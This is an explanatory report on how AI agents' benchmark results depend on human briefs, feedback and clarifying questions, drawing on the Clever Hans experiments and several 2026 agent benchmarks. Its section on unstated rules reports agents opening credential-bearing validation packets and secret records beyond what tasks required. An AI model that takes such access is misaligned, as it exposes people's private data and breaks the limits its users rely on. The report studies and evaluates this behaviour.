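# How far AI performance depends on human framing and feedback

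## What people contribute to an AI result and how to measure it

Almost all the reports, software repairs and research answers that people tend to credit to artificial intelligence (AI) systems also contain human work. Somebody picked the problem, described it, supplied the data, pointed out mistakes along the way and decided that the output was good enough to use. How well the system would have done without that work is an empirical question, and it matters to employers considering handing a whole job to AI and to governments worried about systems acting without supervision.

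### One request from start to finish

Suppose an analyst at a chain of shops wants a sales report from an AI agent. Revenue fell in the third quarter and she suspects the northern shops, so before typing anything, she decides to compare regions rather than products or prices. She then asks for two pages on third-quarter sales by region for a board meeting, and tells the agent to subtract returned goods and ignore a shop that closed in July. All of this is *framing*, which means choosing a problem and stating its goal, context and constraints before the system starts. If she forgets to mention the returns, her request shows *underspecification*, which means that information the agent needs to do what she wants is missing or ambiguous.

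She also connects the agent to the sales database and to a program that runs code. An *agent* is a model that uses tools over many steps to carry out a task. The *model* is a program that has learned patterns from a very large body of text and produces new text in response to its input. The *harness* is the software around the model that supplies its context, tools, memory and working loop. A model needs a harness to use tools such as the database, so every agent has one.

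Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, found no standard definition of "agent", and the big AI companies define it differently. OpenAI describes agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic stresses that the model directs its own processes and tool use. OpenAI's definition includes independence, which complicates measuring how independent an agent is.

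Halfway through, the agent drafts a report showing a 12% drop in northern sales. The analyst knows that head office moved two large northern shops into another region in August, and she tells the agent. This is *feedback*, information a person gives about the work after it has begun. It is also an *intervention*, which is any human action that changes an agent's work before it finishes. Editing the spreadsheet herself or stopping the agent would also have been interventions. *Oversight* covers watching, approving, stopping and reviewing, whether or not anything changes as a result. At the end she checks the totals against the accounts and accepts the two-page report, which doesn't show the board any of these steps.

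The invented analyst resembles real users in at least one respect. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, its coding agent. A typical session had about four turns, and each message from the person led the agent to take around ten actions. Anthropic had a model read the transcripts and attribute each meaningful decision to the person or the agent. People made about 70% of the planning decisions (what to do, which approach to take, what counts as done) and about 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change and what code to write.

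### Levels of autonomy and shares of the work

How much the analyst does herself depends partly on the agent's design. Engineers have long graded how work is divided between people and machines. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for operating undersea machines remotely, and the car industry has its own levels for self-driving. For AI agents, *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) proposes five levels, each named after the role left to the user.

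In one example, a user asks an AI agent for help in understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. The model and its tools stay the same, but the user can take one of five roles. As an *operator*, she plans the research, and the agent suggests search terms or summarises a page when she wants it to. As a *collaborator*, she edits the agent's draft plan, does some of the tasks herself and can take over the rest. As a *consultant*, she mostly answers questions and comments on the work while the agent plans and carries it out, and she may have no way to take over directly. As an *approver*, she hears from the agent only when it needs permission for a risky step. As an *observer*, she only monitors the agent.

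Since the model is the same throughout, autonomy here is a design decision, separate from capability. Feng and colleagues point out that a very capable agent has low autonomy if it must consult its user before each action, whereas an agent that can use only a calculator has high autonomy if it runs all day unattended. Hours of unattended work therefore reflect an agent's settings, and show its ability only if the work is good. Approvals are also a poor proxy for human input. According to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, experienced users let the agent run longer without approving each step but interrupt it more often during complex tasks.

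AI companies have begun to publish such figures about themselves. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* uses three measures, including the amount of AI research and development that AI performs. The rating comes from the research group Epoch AI, which divided the work of a frontier AI company into over sixty tasks and scored each from 0 to 5 for automation. At level 4, the AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises, and at level 5 it works without human involvement. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports Anthropic's own result for August 2026, when Claude had reached level 4 for 26% of the work, up from under 1% in February, and level 5 for none of it.

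These numbers describe who does what, but not how much each contribution is worth. The analyst's remark about the two relocated shops was one of perhaps forty decisions, and without it the report would have attributed the problem to the wrong region. A count of decisions gives her choice of font the same weight. To measure an input's value, someone has to remove it and see how the result changes.

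### Clever Hans and the blind questioner

The classic case of taking an input away is that of Hans, a horse that Wilhelm von Osten, a former mathematics teacher, exhibited in Berlin in the early 1900s. Hans tapped out answers to sums with his hoof and also seemed to read, spell, tell the time and recognise musical tones. Fraud looked unlikely, because Hans also answered strangers when von Osten was away, and in September 1904 a commission of thirteen men reported that it had found no tricks. That autumn Oskar Pfungst, a co-worker of the psychologist Carl Stumpf, ran a long series of controlled tests. He published his account, *Clever Hans*, in German in 1907.

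In his main control, Pfungst varied whether the questioner knew the answer and kept the horse, the questions and the courtyard the same. Hans got 8% of 49 answers right when nobody present could see the numeral on the card, and 98% of 42 when the questioner knew it. To test addition, von Osten whispered one number into the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so neither man knew the sum. Hans got 3 of 31 sums right, then 29 of 31 when they repeated each test after both men knew the sum. Pfungst alternated the two kinds of trial, so tiredness or a bad mood could not explain the failures.

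To find out which sense Hans used to pick up cues from the questioner, Pfungst fitted him with large blinders. Hans was right 89% of the time when he could see the questioner, but gave only 2 correct answers out of 35 when he could not. He wore the blinders in both conditions, so discomfort could not explain the difference. Smaller blinders, which von Osten had preferred, gave unclear results, probably because Hans could see around them. The cue was the questioner's posture. People leaned forward slightly after asking a question, which started Hans tapping, and jerked their heads up very slightly when he reached the right number, which stopped him. Pfungst then asked for 3 plus 4 but deliberately stayed bent forward until the count reached 14, and Hans tapped 14.

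Using a questioner who does not know the answers only works as a control if nobody else present knows them either. When such a questioner tested Hans on the calendar, the horse still got 4 dates out of 14 right. His keeper was standing nearby and happened to know which weekdays those dates fell on. Hans stopped getting answers right once the questions moved to more remote dates.

The questioners did not need to be dishonest to cause this, and expert observers had missed the movements for months. The analyst could make the same mistake. If she already knows the correct total, she may query every wrong figure, say nothing about the right one, and come away impressed by the agent. The equivalent of Pfungst's test is to have someone who does not know the total take over her side of the conversation. If the agent still reaches the correct total, it found the answer itself; otherwise, she was supplying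 it. Some critics suspect the same of chatbots in general, claiming that these systems mirror their users.

The comparison with Hans has a limit, though. Hans lacked the skill people credited him with, while an agent that has never heard about the two relocated shops lacks a fact, and a human consultant would fail in the same way. If performance drops when an input is removed, the result depended on that input. Finding out whether the cause is missing ability or missing information takes a further test, such as giving a competent person the same incomplete request.

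### A contribution is a difference

The reasoning carries over to AI directly. The contribution of an input is the performance with that input minus the performance without it, all else fixed:

contribution = success rate with the input − success rate without the input

To measure what people contribute, researchers usually need a *benchmark*, a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. The *success rate* is the share of attempts that pass. *Autonomous performance* is the result when nobody gives any input between the task statement and the final output. A person's contribution can be negative, for example when a confident but wrong correction spoils a good draft.

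The hard part of measuring a person's contribution is holding all else fixed. If the analyst replies "that's wrong, try again" and the second draft is right, she has told the agent that its first draft was wrong, but she has also given it a second attempt and more computing time. A fair baseline would let the agent try twice without her, or try again after a message that doesn't say whether the first draft was right. Otherwise, her measured contribution includes whatever the agent would have fixed anyway.

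The fixed part also includes the human input to the model's training. People wrote the text the model learned from, and others rated its answers or wrote examples for it to imitate, so human input lies behind every output of every such model. But this input is the same whether or not the analyst gives feedback, so it cancels out in the subtraction. Measuring how far a model depends on its training data would take a different experiment, one that trains the model again on other data. The question here is how far performance depends on human input during use.

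Even with a clean experiment, there is a problem with the idea of *the* human contribution. Take an invented agent that writes sales reports under four conditions:

| | With feedback | Without feedback | Worth of feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precise brief | 80% | 60% | 20 points |
| Vague brief | 65% | 20% | 45 points |
| Worth of a precise brief | 15 points | 40 points | |

Feedback is worth 20 or 45 points, depending on the brief. The contributions of the brief and the feedback overlap, because much of the feedback supplies what a vague brief left out. For example, an analyst who forgot to mention returned goods can still do so when she sees the draft.

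Because the effects of the brief and feedback overlap, no single figure captures the human share. Going from the worst cell to the best gains 60 points. If the precise brief comes first, it adds 40 points and feedback adds 20; if feedback comes first, it adds 45 and the brief adds 15. The brief therefore accounts for either two thirds or one quarter of the gain, depending on the order. Averaging over the orders, a method the game theorist Lloyd Shapley devised for dividing a coalition's winnings, gives 27.5 points for the brief and 32.5 for feedback. This is a convenient convention, but it doesn't describe any actual user's situation, since each user has either written a good brief or hasn't. The remaining 20% isn't purely the machine's share either, because someone chose the problem and connected the database.

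Inputs can also reinforce each other. If an agent can use an expert's corrections only when it has the right data, then each input is worth more when the other is present, and the pattern in the table reverses. A measured contribution applies only to the model, harness and set of tasks used to measure it, so it can become outdated as models improve. For example, a stronger model might score 78% from the precise brief alone, and feedback would then add 2 points instead of 20.

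Chance also affects the results, because the same agent can succeed on one run and fail on the next. With 100 independent runs in each cell, the 20-point effect has a 95% margin of error of about 12 points. That is enough runs to distinguish a 20-point effect from zero, but not reliably from a 15-point effect.

Most evidence from real work is weaker than such an experiment. Anthropic found that sessions reached its strictest measure of success 15% of the time when the user looked like a novice, and 28 to 33% of the time when the user looked intermediate or better. It compared sessions with the same kind of work, estimated value, month and subject, from people in similar occupations, but nobody assigned expertise at random. A model rated expertise partly by whether the user corrected Claude or Claude corrected the user, so the rating may also reflect how well the session was going. The gap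 suggests that knowing the subject helps, but its size doesn't measure how much expertise contributes.

### Three comparisons that people confuse

Much of the disagreement about how good AI systems are arises because people subtract different baselines from the results. In the earlier example of the precise brief, we can suppose that the analyst gets 75% of her reports right without AI.

If an AI agent scores 60% alone and 80% with a person's feedback, she adds 20 points to the AI's score. If she scores 75% alone, the AI adds only 5 points to hers. Because she scores higher alone than the AI does, those 5 points are also the *synergy*, the amount by which a team beats the better of its two members. A sceptic can quote the 20 points and a manager deciding whether to buy the software can quote the 5, while agreeing on every fact. It is a mistake to read a study in which people did better with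 AI than without it as evidence that the AI could have done the job by itself, because the study may never have tested the AI alone.

The remaining comparison is between judged quality and actual quality. Say the board is happy with 95 of 100 reports, but an audit finds that only 80 were right. The 95 measures *apparent competence*, how capable the system seems to the people judging it. Better charts and a more confident tone could raise the 95 without changing the 80. If an experiment scores both of its conditions by asking people whether they liked the result, it measures a contribution to approval, which may not be a contribution to accuracy.

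Success with AI is hard to measure separately from people's reports of it. Anthropic tried by distinguishing "judged success", where a model reads the transcript and decides whether the person got what they wanted, from "verified success", which also requires at least one hard signal. Passing tests and committed code count as hard signals, but so does explicit approval from the user. In sessions that produced code, managers had the highest rate of verified success, slightly above software engineers. Anthropic concedes that managers may just be more likely to say so when they get what they asked for.

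## What happens when the task statement leaves information out

In the invented table, the agent scored 40 points lower with a vague brief when nobody gave feedback. Several groups have run real versions of that comparison by taking a task that agents can do, removing something from the instructions and running it again. Scores often fall by 40 points or more, but the size of the drop depends heavily on what the brief leaves out and how the researchers picked their tasks.

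### Goals, context and constraints

Suppose the analyst's database holds a draft sales table, a final one, and staff records that the agent should not open. A complete brief needs a goal (two pages on third-quarter sales by region), context (use the final table) and a constraint (leave the staff records alone). Without the goal, the agent knows which table to use and which records to avoid, but must guess what the analyst wants. Without the context, it knows that it has to write a regional report but not which table to trust. Without the constraint, it can write the report but has no instruction to stay out of the staff records.

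A user can also mention something without making it clear. For example, "Do something useful with the sales figures" is an ambiguous goal because a chart, a forecast and a one-line total would all satisfy it.

In *AM-BENCH*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) made these changes to 48 tasks from two existing benchmarks. The tasks include setting file permissions, transcribing audio and scheduling meetings. Each has a complete version and six altered ones, in which the goal, the context or the constraints are either ambiguous or missing. In one task, which is close to the analyst's, the agent reads a sales policy and a list of transactions, then writes a summary and a report. The complete version names the authoritative source and shows the exact form of the answer. In the version with ambiguous context, the agent has to pick from the "available task sources". The version with missing context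 also leaves out the instructions for submitting the result.

The researchers tested two DeepSeek models, two OpenAI models and GLM-5.3, each in four harnesses. They ran each task version three times with every pairing of model and harness, for 20,160 runs in total. A run counts as complete if the agent produced the required output and took the required steps. It counts as compliant if the agent's logged actions kept to the rules in the full task statement. A successful run is both complete and compliant. The researchers measured resource use in tokens, the word fragments that models read and write.

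| Gap in the brief | Complete | Compliant | Success | Tokens per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | 106,900 |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% | 126,700 |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 119,500 |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% | 181,100 |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 166,000 |
| Constraint ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% | 125,900 |
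| Constraint missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 138,100 |

On average across the ambiguous and missing versions, unclear goals cut completion by 57.2 points and unclear context cut it by 51.3 points. Unclear context also added about 66,600 tokens per run. Unclear constraints cut completion by only 2.1 points but cut compliance by 73.0 points.

Some of the drop in scores when goals are unclear comes from sensible behaviour, since a human contractor would also ask for more information if a brief had no goal. Nobody answered the agents' questions, so an agent that stopped to ask what the goal was got the same score as one that gave up. When Huang and colleagues looked more closely at GLM-5.3 in the Codex harness, they found that with the goal missing, it left the task unfinished without breaking a rule in 112 of 141 runs. It had asked for more information in 55 of those 112.

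When the context was unclear, the agents probably used the extra tokens for searching. The tasks include decoy tools that return, for example, archived data or another team's figures. GLM-5.3 in Codex called one of these decoys in 1% of runs with the complete brief and in 75% with ambiguous context. The agents used slightly fewer tokens when context was missing than when it was ambiguous, but they also finished less of the work.

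Agents also succeed less consistently when the brief is incomplete. With complete briefs, they succeeded at least once in three tries on 85.0% of tasks and all three times on 67.0%. With an ambiguous goal, the figures were 39.7% and 10.8%. So agents could usually repeat a success when the brief was complete, but not when the goal was ambiguous. One good answer to a vague request is therefore weak evidence that the next attempt will succeed.

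Scores on complete briefs are also a poor guide to scores on incomplete ones. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest success rate of the five models with complete briefs, about 84%, but came fourth with incomplete ones, at 17%. DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 82% with complete briefs and came first with incomplete ones, at 25%. Most benchmarks give agents complete briefs, so their rankings may not hold for users who write incomplete ones.

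### Breaking a rule nobody stated

Agents whose task statement left out a constraint finished slightly more runs than agents given the complete brief, but every finished run broke that constraint. Holding agents to a rule they never saw looks unfair, and the wording of the tasks makes it look more so.

In one task, the agent finds times for a customer meeting and drafts the invitation. The complete request forbids opening protected profiles and validation packets, and the description of the tool that fetches the packet warns that it exposes credentials and isn't needed. The version with the constraint missing removes both the prohibition and the warning. Instead, the tool's description offers the complete validation packet "for this task", and the request encourages the agent to use any validation material that looks useful. An agent that opens the packet is following its instructions, and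 a new employee would probably open it too.

This version therefore drops a rule and also invites the agent to break it. The guidance that Huang and colleagues used for writing these versions allowed such invitations, so other tasks may contain them too. The fall in compliance from 98.7% to 4.7% therefore doesn't show how often agents overstep when a user simply forgets to state a rule. Testing that would take a version that only drops the rule, ideally attempted by people as well as agents.

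The altered description gives the agents a reason to open the packet, which weakens the remaining case against them. That case is that they didn't need the packet, because with the complete brief they finished the same tasks and almost never opened it. Under the security principle of least privilege, a person or program uses only the access that the job requires, even if nobody repeats the rule, so an agent following it would need such a reason before opening the packet.

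The ambiguous version is a fairer test because it gives agents only part of a rule, and so a reason to ask the user. In this version, the meeting request tells the agent to decide for itself whether it needs a certain profile and not to retrieve anything clearly secret. Across all tasks with ambiguous constraints, compliance was 46.6%, and agents asked the user a question in only 5.8% of runs. Even here, though, the packet's description presents it as part of the submission and doesn't mention what is inside.

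If the analyst forgets to mention the staff records and the agent reads them, the harm is the same whoever is to blame. The salaries have entered the agent's context, and she is unlikely to find out from the report. In a task about web-access logs, one DeepSeek model wrote byte-identical reports in all twelve runs that the researchers compared, even though it had read secret material in only some of them.

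Questions from the agent help little when the missing information is a constraint. To estimate how much answers would have helped, Huang and colleagues replaced the result of each run in which the agent asked a question with the average result of the same model and harness on the complete task. When the goal was missing, agents asked in 31.8% of runs, and answers would have raised success from 12.5% to an estimated 36.6%. When the constraint was missing, they asked in only 4.9% of runs, and success would have risen from 0 to 3.2%. The method assumes a perfect answer and ignores any rule the agent broke before asking, so it probably overestimates the benefit.

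An agent can notice that a request has no goal, but it can't tell from the request that the writer forgot a rule. The researchers therefore recommend that users short of time state permissions first, then the result they want, then the inputs. This advice follows from their results, but they didn't test it.

### Removing pieces and letting agents ask

In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave their agents someone to ask for missing information. Their method, developed at the data company Scale AI, removes information from well-specified tasks in an existing benchmark. It starts with tasks that agents can already do, so a later failure is more likely to come from the missing information than from a lack of ability.

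A model then reads each task and marks the separate pieces of information in it, such as a file name, a threshold or an output format. It sorts the pieces into goals, constraints, inputs and context. (Inputs are the data and where to find them, which Huang and colleagues count as context.) It also gives each piece two scores of 0, 0.5 or 1. Criticality is how badly the task fails if the agent uses the wrong value, and guessability is how easily the agent could recover the right value by itself. The two combine into a ranking of which pieces to remove:

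priority = criticality × (1 − guessability)

The required name of an output file scores 1 × (1 − 0) = 1, because an agent cannot work it out. The name of an input file scores 1 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.5, because the agent might find it by listing the folder.

Next, the model rewrites the task without one or two of the pieces. In one payroll task, the agent must use an attendance file and a list of salary rates to calculate each employee's total earnings, then create a spreadsheet with columns for names and total earnings. The shortened version doesn't mention the calculation. Many readers would still guess from the column headings that it was needed, so it is hard to tell from the wording alone whether the omission matters.

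The researchers run agents on each shortened task several times and classify the missing information by how many runs succeed. They call it outcome-critical if every run fails, divergent if only some succeed, and benign if all succeed. They discard cases where the deletion has left a different but complete task, as when "find all users between 18 and 34" becomes "find all users".

Finally, they run the agents again with a tool for questioning a *simulated user*, a model that plays the person in an evaluation. The simulated user has the complete task and a list of the removed pieces, and it answers only questions about the removed pieces.

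On MCP-Atlas, a benchmark of tasks that require tools from many outside services, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 solved 100% of the tasks when their statements were complete, 60.5% when one piece of information was missing, and 38.7% when two were missing. When it could ask a simulated user for the missing information, it solved 73.7% of the tasks with one piece missing, a gain of 13.2 points, and 80.6% of those with two missing, a gain of 41.9 points. These percentages are consistent with 38 tasks in the first group and 62 in the second, so the 13.2-point gain comes from five tasks. The gain was probably larger with two pieces missing because the simulated user had more information to supply. The difference between 73.7% and 80.6% is small enough to be chance.

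A task counts as solved here if the agent succeeds in at least one of three runs, so all the figures would be lower for a user who runs it once.

Pu and colleagues also found that vague wording can lower success more than omitting a detail. In a check with Google's Gemini 3 Flash, the model solved 29.6% of tasks when the researchers deleted a detail and 19.2% when they replaced it with a phrase such as "the file". In Huang and colleagues' results, by contrast, missing information lowered success more than ambiguous information did, for goals, context and constraints alike. Both results can be right because the alterations differ. An ambiguous brief in *AM-BENCH* often keeps the right option among several plausible ones, while a brief with missing information omits nearly everything about the goal, context or constraint in question. Replacing a detail with "the file" leaves a sentence that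 looks complete, so the agent may guess without detecting that anything is missing.

### The choice of tasks behind the drop

The 40-point drop depends on how the test cases were selected, so it doesn't measure the usual effect of a user forgetting one detail. Opus 4.5 scored 100% on the complete tasks because a task qualified only if Opus 4.5 and two other models had each solved it. The researchers made 666 shortened versions of those tasks and sampled 100 in fixed proportions: 50 outcome-critical, 30 divergent and 20 benign. Half the test therefore consists of cases picked because agents had failed them in the trial runs.

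The overall score depends heavily on the mix of tasks. Without the chance to ask, Opus 4.5 solved 14% of the outcome-critical tasks, 73% of the divergent ones and 90% of the benign ones, which gives 47% overall in the chosen mix. If the test had contained 20 outcome-critical tasks and 50 benign ones, the same solve rates would give about 70% overall, and the loss would shrink from 53 points to 30. Neither mix comes from a sample of real requests. The method also deliberately removes information that is important and hard to guess, whereas people tend to leave out what seems obvious to them.

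The comparison between asking and not asking is more reliable, because both conditions use the same incomplete tasks. On the outcome-critical ones, asking raised Opus 4.5's score from 14% to 70%, so the missing information accounts for most of its failures there. But when the researchers added the tool for asking questions, they also told the agent that an automatic grader would look for exact answers and that the task "may be missing critical information", which is a large hint. A third condition, with the warning but no one to ask, would show how much of the gain came from the agent being more careful.

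The recovery also varies a great deal by benchmark. On SWE-Bench Pro, where the tasks are repairs to real software, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 sent questions in 81% of runs, and its score rose from 69% to 91%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 sent questions in 11% of runs, and its score stayed at 79%. On TheAgentCompany, a simulated workplace, GPT-5.2 sent questions in 87% of runs but gained only 6.5 points. Those tasks are hard even with complete instructions, and an agent that is given a missing file name can still fail because it can't operate the website.

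### Whether agents notice a gap

Opus 4.5 recovered well because it asked questions after a warning that it might need to. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026), by Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues, tests whether agents realise that they need help by withholding necessary information and leaving them to decide whether to ask for it. Frontier models passed 75–89% of the tasks when they had complete information, but 4–24% when they had to decide whether to ask.

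A benchmark that rewarded every useful question would be easy to cheat, since an agent could ask about everything. Elfeki and colleagues therefore use a score called Ask-F1, which combines precision (the share of questions that address a real gap) with recall (the share of real gaps that the agent asks about). An F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

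If a task statement leaves out four details, an agent that asks twenty questions and covers all four has 100% recall but 20% precision, for an Ask-F1 of 0.33. An agent that asks two questions, each about a different missing detail, has 100% precision and 50% recall, and scores 0.67. The second agent still lacks half of the missing details, so a higher Ask-F1 doesn't guarantee a finished task.

Agents can learn to ask for missing information more effectively. The researchers used the score as a reward in training a 32-billion-parameter model, and the model improved both at asking and at finishing tasks, including in domains outside its training. The low pass rates therefore reflect the models' existing training, and further training could raise them.

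How often agents ask questions also depends on what they are told about the user. Pu and colleagues ran Sonnet 4.5 on 100 incomplete tasks, three times each, with different notes about the user's availability. When the note described a user waiting to answer, the agent asked 266 questions and passed 64.9% of the tasks' checkpoints. When it described a busy executive whom the agent should interrupt only to avoid a factual failure, the agent asked 124 questions and passed 56.0%. The harness also affects how often agents ask. In Huang and colleagues' tests, agents asked in 27% of runs with one harness and in 9 to 11% with the other three.

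A model can therefore ask few questions because of an instruction, and some of those instructions make sense because each question interrupts somebody. GPT-5.2 asked in 97% of its MCP-Atlas runs and gained about as much as Sonnet 4.5, which asked in 73%, and Sonnet gained more than twice as much per question. Whether the extra questions are worthwhile depends on how much the user's time matters compared with avoiding a wrong report, and Pu and colleagues didn't assign a value to either.

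### When the missing piece arrives

The analyst could also realise her omission partway through the task. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) measured how much the delay matters, using 84 of the incomplete tasks from *LHAW*. They stopped the agent from asking questions and sent it the missing information in a message written like a user's afterthought. They sent the message after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the average length of a run with the complete brief. For comparison, some runs had the complete brief from the start and others never received the missing information.

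They expected the value of a late answer to depend on how much work already rests on a wrong guess:

value at time t ≤ value at the start × (1 − share of steps so far that depend on the missing piece)

On this account, if 60% of the agent's steps so far depended on which sales table was the right one, learning the answer now is worth at most 40% of what it was worth at the start. The value of learning the goal should fall quickly because a goal affects almost every step, whereas an input such as the sales table affects only the steps that use it.

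The table gives the percentage of tasks solved at least once in three runs, for two of the benchmarks.

| Missing piece | Complete brief | At 10% | At 30% | At 50% | At 70% | At 90% | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, MCP-Atlas | 80 | 78 | 50 | 44 | 39 | 39 | 40 |
| Input, MCP-Atlas | 57 | 46 | 36 | 36 | 32 | 25 | 33 |
| Goal, SWE-Bench Pro | 83 | 86 | 81 | 67 | 81 | 71 | 46 |
| Input, SWE-Bench Pro | 83 | 100 | 92 | 79 | 79 | 75 | 63 |

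On MCP-Atlas, as predicted, giving the agent the goal 10% of the way through a run helps almost as much as a complete brief, and giving it at 70% doesn't help at all. Inputs lose their value more slowly. The abstract makes the stronger claim that any clarification after the midpoint leaves the agent worse off than never asking. The SWE-Bench Pro results contradict this, since even at 90% both kinds of information are better than none. On MCP-Atlas, the claim rests mainly on the fall from 33% to 25% for inputs, a difference of about two of 28 task-model pairs.

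The two benchmarks may differ because code is easy to rewrite. The formula treats a step taken on a wrong guess as lost, but an agent that learns the right goal late can often throw away its patch and write another. The timing also makes late messages on SWE-Bench Pro look somewhat better than they are, because some tasks take an average of one step with the complete brief, so all five "delays" deliver the message at the first step. The data do support settling goals at the very beginning of short tasks that use tools.

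Gulati and colleagues ran three models for 100 sessions each on incomplete TheAgentCompany tasks, with a tool for asking questions turned on. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, on average halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. On tasks from the same benchmark, Pu and colleagues recorded rates of 87%, 79% and 32% for the same three models. The two sets of tasks overlapped only partly, but Pu and colleagues' prompt warned that information might be missing, which probably explains some of the gap. If so, agents ask much less in ordinary use than in tests where they are told something may be missing.

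Asking more often didn't bring more success. GPT-5.2 succeeded in 3% of the sessions and Sonnet 4.5 in 11%. We can't separate the effect of question quality from other differences between the models, because the comparison covers three models and seven underlying tasks, and success was so rare.

### Instructions that come in pieces

In a chat, people often give their requirements a little at a time. Laban and Hayashi (2025) studied this in an earlier generation of models in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*. They split complete instructions for six kinds of task, including writing code and database queries, into series of short messages. One arithmetic problem asks how long Jay needs to make 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and 2 melt every 15 minutes. In the split version, the first message asks only how long until Jay is ready for the snowball fight. Later messages give the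 number of snowballs he needs, how fast he makes them and how fast they melt, with at most one of these details per turn.

Fifteen models averaged about 90% when they received the whole instruction at once and 65% when they received it in pieces. Every model did worse with the pieces, even in conversations of only two turns. The size of the drop is less certain than its direction, because the paper's abstract reports an average drop of 39% while its first figure shows 35%.

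Splitting an instruction also rewords it, which could lose information. To check for this, Laban and Hayashi included a control that gives the model all the reworded pieces at once, as bullet points in a single message. If a model does well with the original instruction and with the bullet points but badly when the pieces arrive one by one, the rewording can't be the cause. Pfungst used the same logic when he had Hans wear blinders in both conditions.

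The researchers divide the loss into two parts. Aptitude is how well a model does in its best conversations, and unreliability is the gap between its best and worst ones. Aptitude fell a little and unreliability rose a lot, much like the drop in repeatable success that Huang and colleagues found with vague goals. The models tended to offer a full solution too early, fill the gaps with assumptions and keep relying on that first attempt after the facts had changed. In the snowball problem, a model that answers "three hours" before it gets the detail about melting needs to discard that answer, but often builds on it instead.

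These models included GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which are now well out of date, so the 25-point drop shouldn't be used as an estimate for current models. The closest later evidence is the timing experiment, which gave newer models one missing piece of information late. On MCP-Atlas, supplying the goal late still helped little. But those agents were carrying out long tasks with tools, while Laban and Hayashi's models were mostly answering in a chat, so a weakness in one setting may not carry over to the other.

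### The limits of simulated users

Huang and colleagues used no user, but the other experiments whose designs are described above replaced the user with a program or a script. This makes thousands of conversations practical and keeps the user's behaviour roughly constant, but it also removes much of what makes real users difficult.

The simulated user in *LHAW* sees the complete task and a list of what the researchers removed from it. A real analyst has no such list, and she may not know which table is final, or may have left out the closed shop because she forgot that it had closed. She may also misread the agent's question or take an hour to answer it. The agents recovered from 47% to 78% on MCP-Atlas with quick, accurate answers, so the recovery would probably be smaller with real users.

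Laban and Hayashi likewise conclude that their figures probably understate the loss in real conversations. Their simulated user always ends up supplying everything the model needs and rarely wanders off the subject. When they inspected several hundred conversations by hand, they found simulation errors in under 5% of them, and errors that hurt the tested model in under 2%.

That doesn't quite follow, because real users also help in ways that simulated ones don't. Laban and Hayashi's program chooses which piece of the instruction to reveal next and rephrases it to fit the conversation. It moves on to the next piece even if the model has just given a wrong answer. A person who had asked about the snowballs and got "three hours" might well reply that this can't be right, because some of them melt.

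## Hints, corrections and supervision during the work

When a user replies that "three hours" can't be right because some of the snowballs melt, she tells the model that its answer is wrong and gives it a fact it needs for a better one. The difference matters for judging how dependent a system is, because an agent that lacks only a fact might find it in a better database, while one that can't tell when it has gone wrong needs somebody to watch it.

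### Four kinds of help

Suppose the sales agent drafts its report with the wrong total for the northern region. The analyst might supply a *missing fact*, such as the transfer of two shops to another region. If no file the agent can open records the transfer, the agent could not have discovered it by working harder.

She might instead offer a *diagnosis* or a new method, for example by telling the agent that it has counted online orders twice and should match the tables by order number. The agent already had all the information it needed, but it hadn't looked in the right place. She might also *take over* and write the database query herself. The total is then correct because of her work, so it isn't evidence of what the agent can do.

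Or she might give a *bare verdict* and write only "that's wrong". The agent then knows to keep working, but not where the mistake is. If it has ten equally likely answers, ruling one out raises its chance of success on the next try only from 1 in 10 to 1 in 9. If it has two, the word "wrong" reveals the answer. And if she gives a verdict after every attempt, an agent that understands nothing will still reach the right answer by elimination. Hans the horse needed only this kind of feedback, since he kept tapping until the questioner's head moved.

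### What the hints in Trainee-Bench gave away

In *The Agent's First Day*, Fu, Mei and colleagues (2026) tested how human hints affect a struggling agent's performance. In their benchmark, Trainee-Bench, the agent is an intern at a simulated company, where colleagues and manuals hold information missing from the task statement. Each task has several checkpoints, and the score is the share the agent passes. On a subset of hard tasks, OpenAI's GPT-4o averaged 0.24 without hints and 0.83 with them.

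One of these tasks is to plan an advertising campaign. The agent has a map showing where the target customers live, and it must choose the advertising channels that reach the most people within a budget. One hint gave it the correct population figures, which it had been reading wrongly from the map. Another told it to treat the choice as a knapsack problem, a standard type of problem in which you pick the most valuable set of items that fits a fixed limit. The researchers tried each hint alone and then both together:

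| | Agent's own figures | Correct figures |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's own method | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| Knapsack method | 0.85 | 1.00 |

Judging by these scores, the two hints overlap, since the method hint adds 0.54 when the agent uses its own figures but 0.38 when it has the correct ones. But checkpoint scores give credit for partial work, so the agent scored 0.85 with the right method and the wrong figures even though its answer was wrong. If only finding the best campaign counts as a success, neither hint helped without the other.

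The hints also covered much of the task. Reading the map was part of the agent's job, so supplying the figures was closer to doing part of that job than to providing a missing fact. Recognising a knapsack problem is also most of the thinking, because textbooks contain methods for solving it.

The paper's other detailed example is planning a team event. GPT-4o scored 0.17 on its own, mostly because it chose an invalid date. Giving it the valid dates and the data files raised its score to 0.72. The researchers then explained which data to use and how to work out distances from the map, and finally gave it a complete strategy for finding the best plan. Its score stayed at 0.72 both times because it kept making calculation mistakes.

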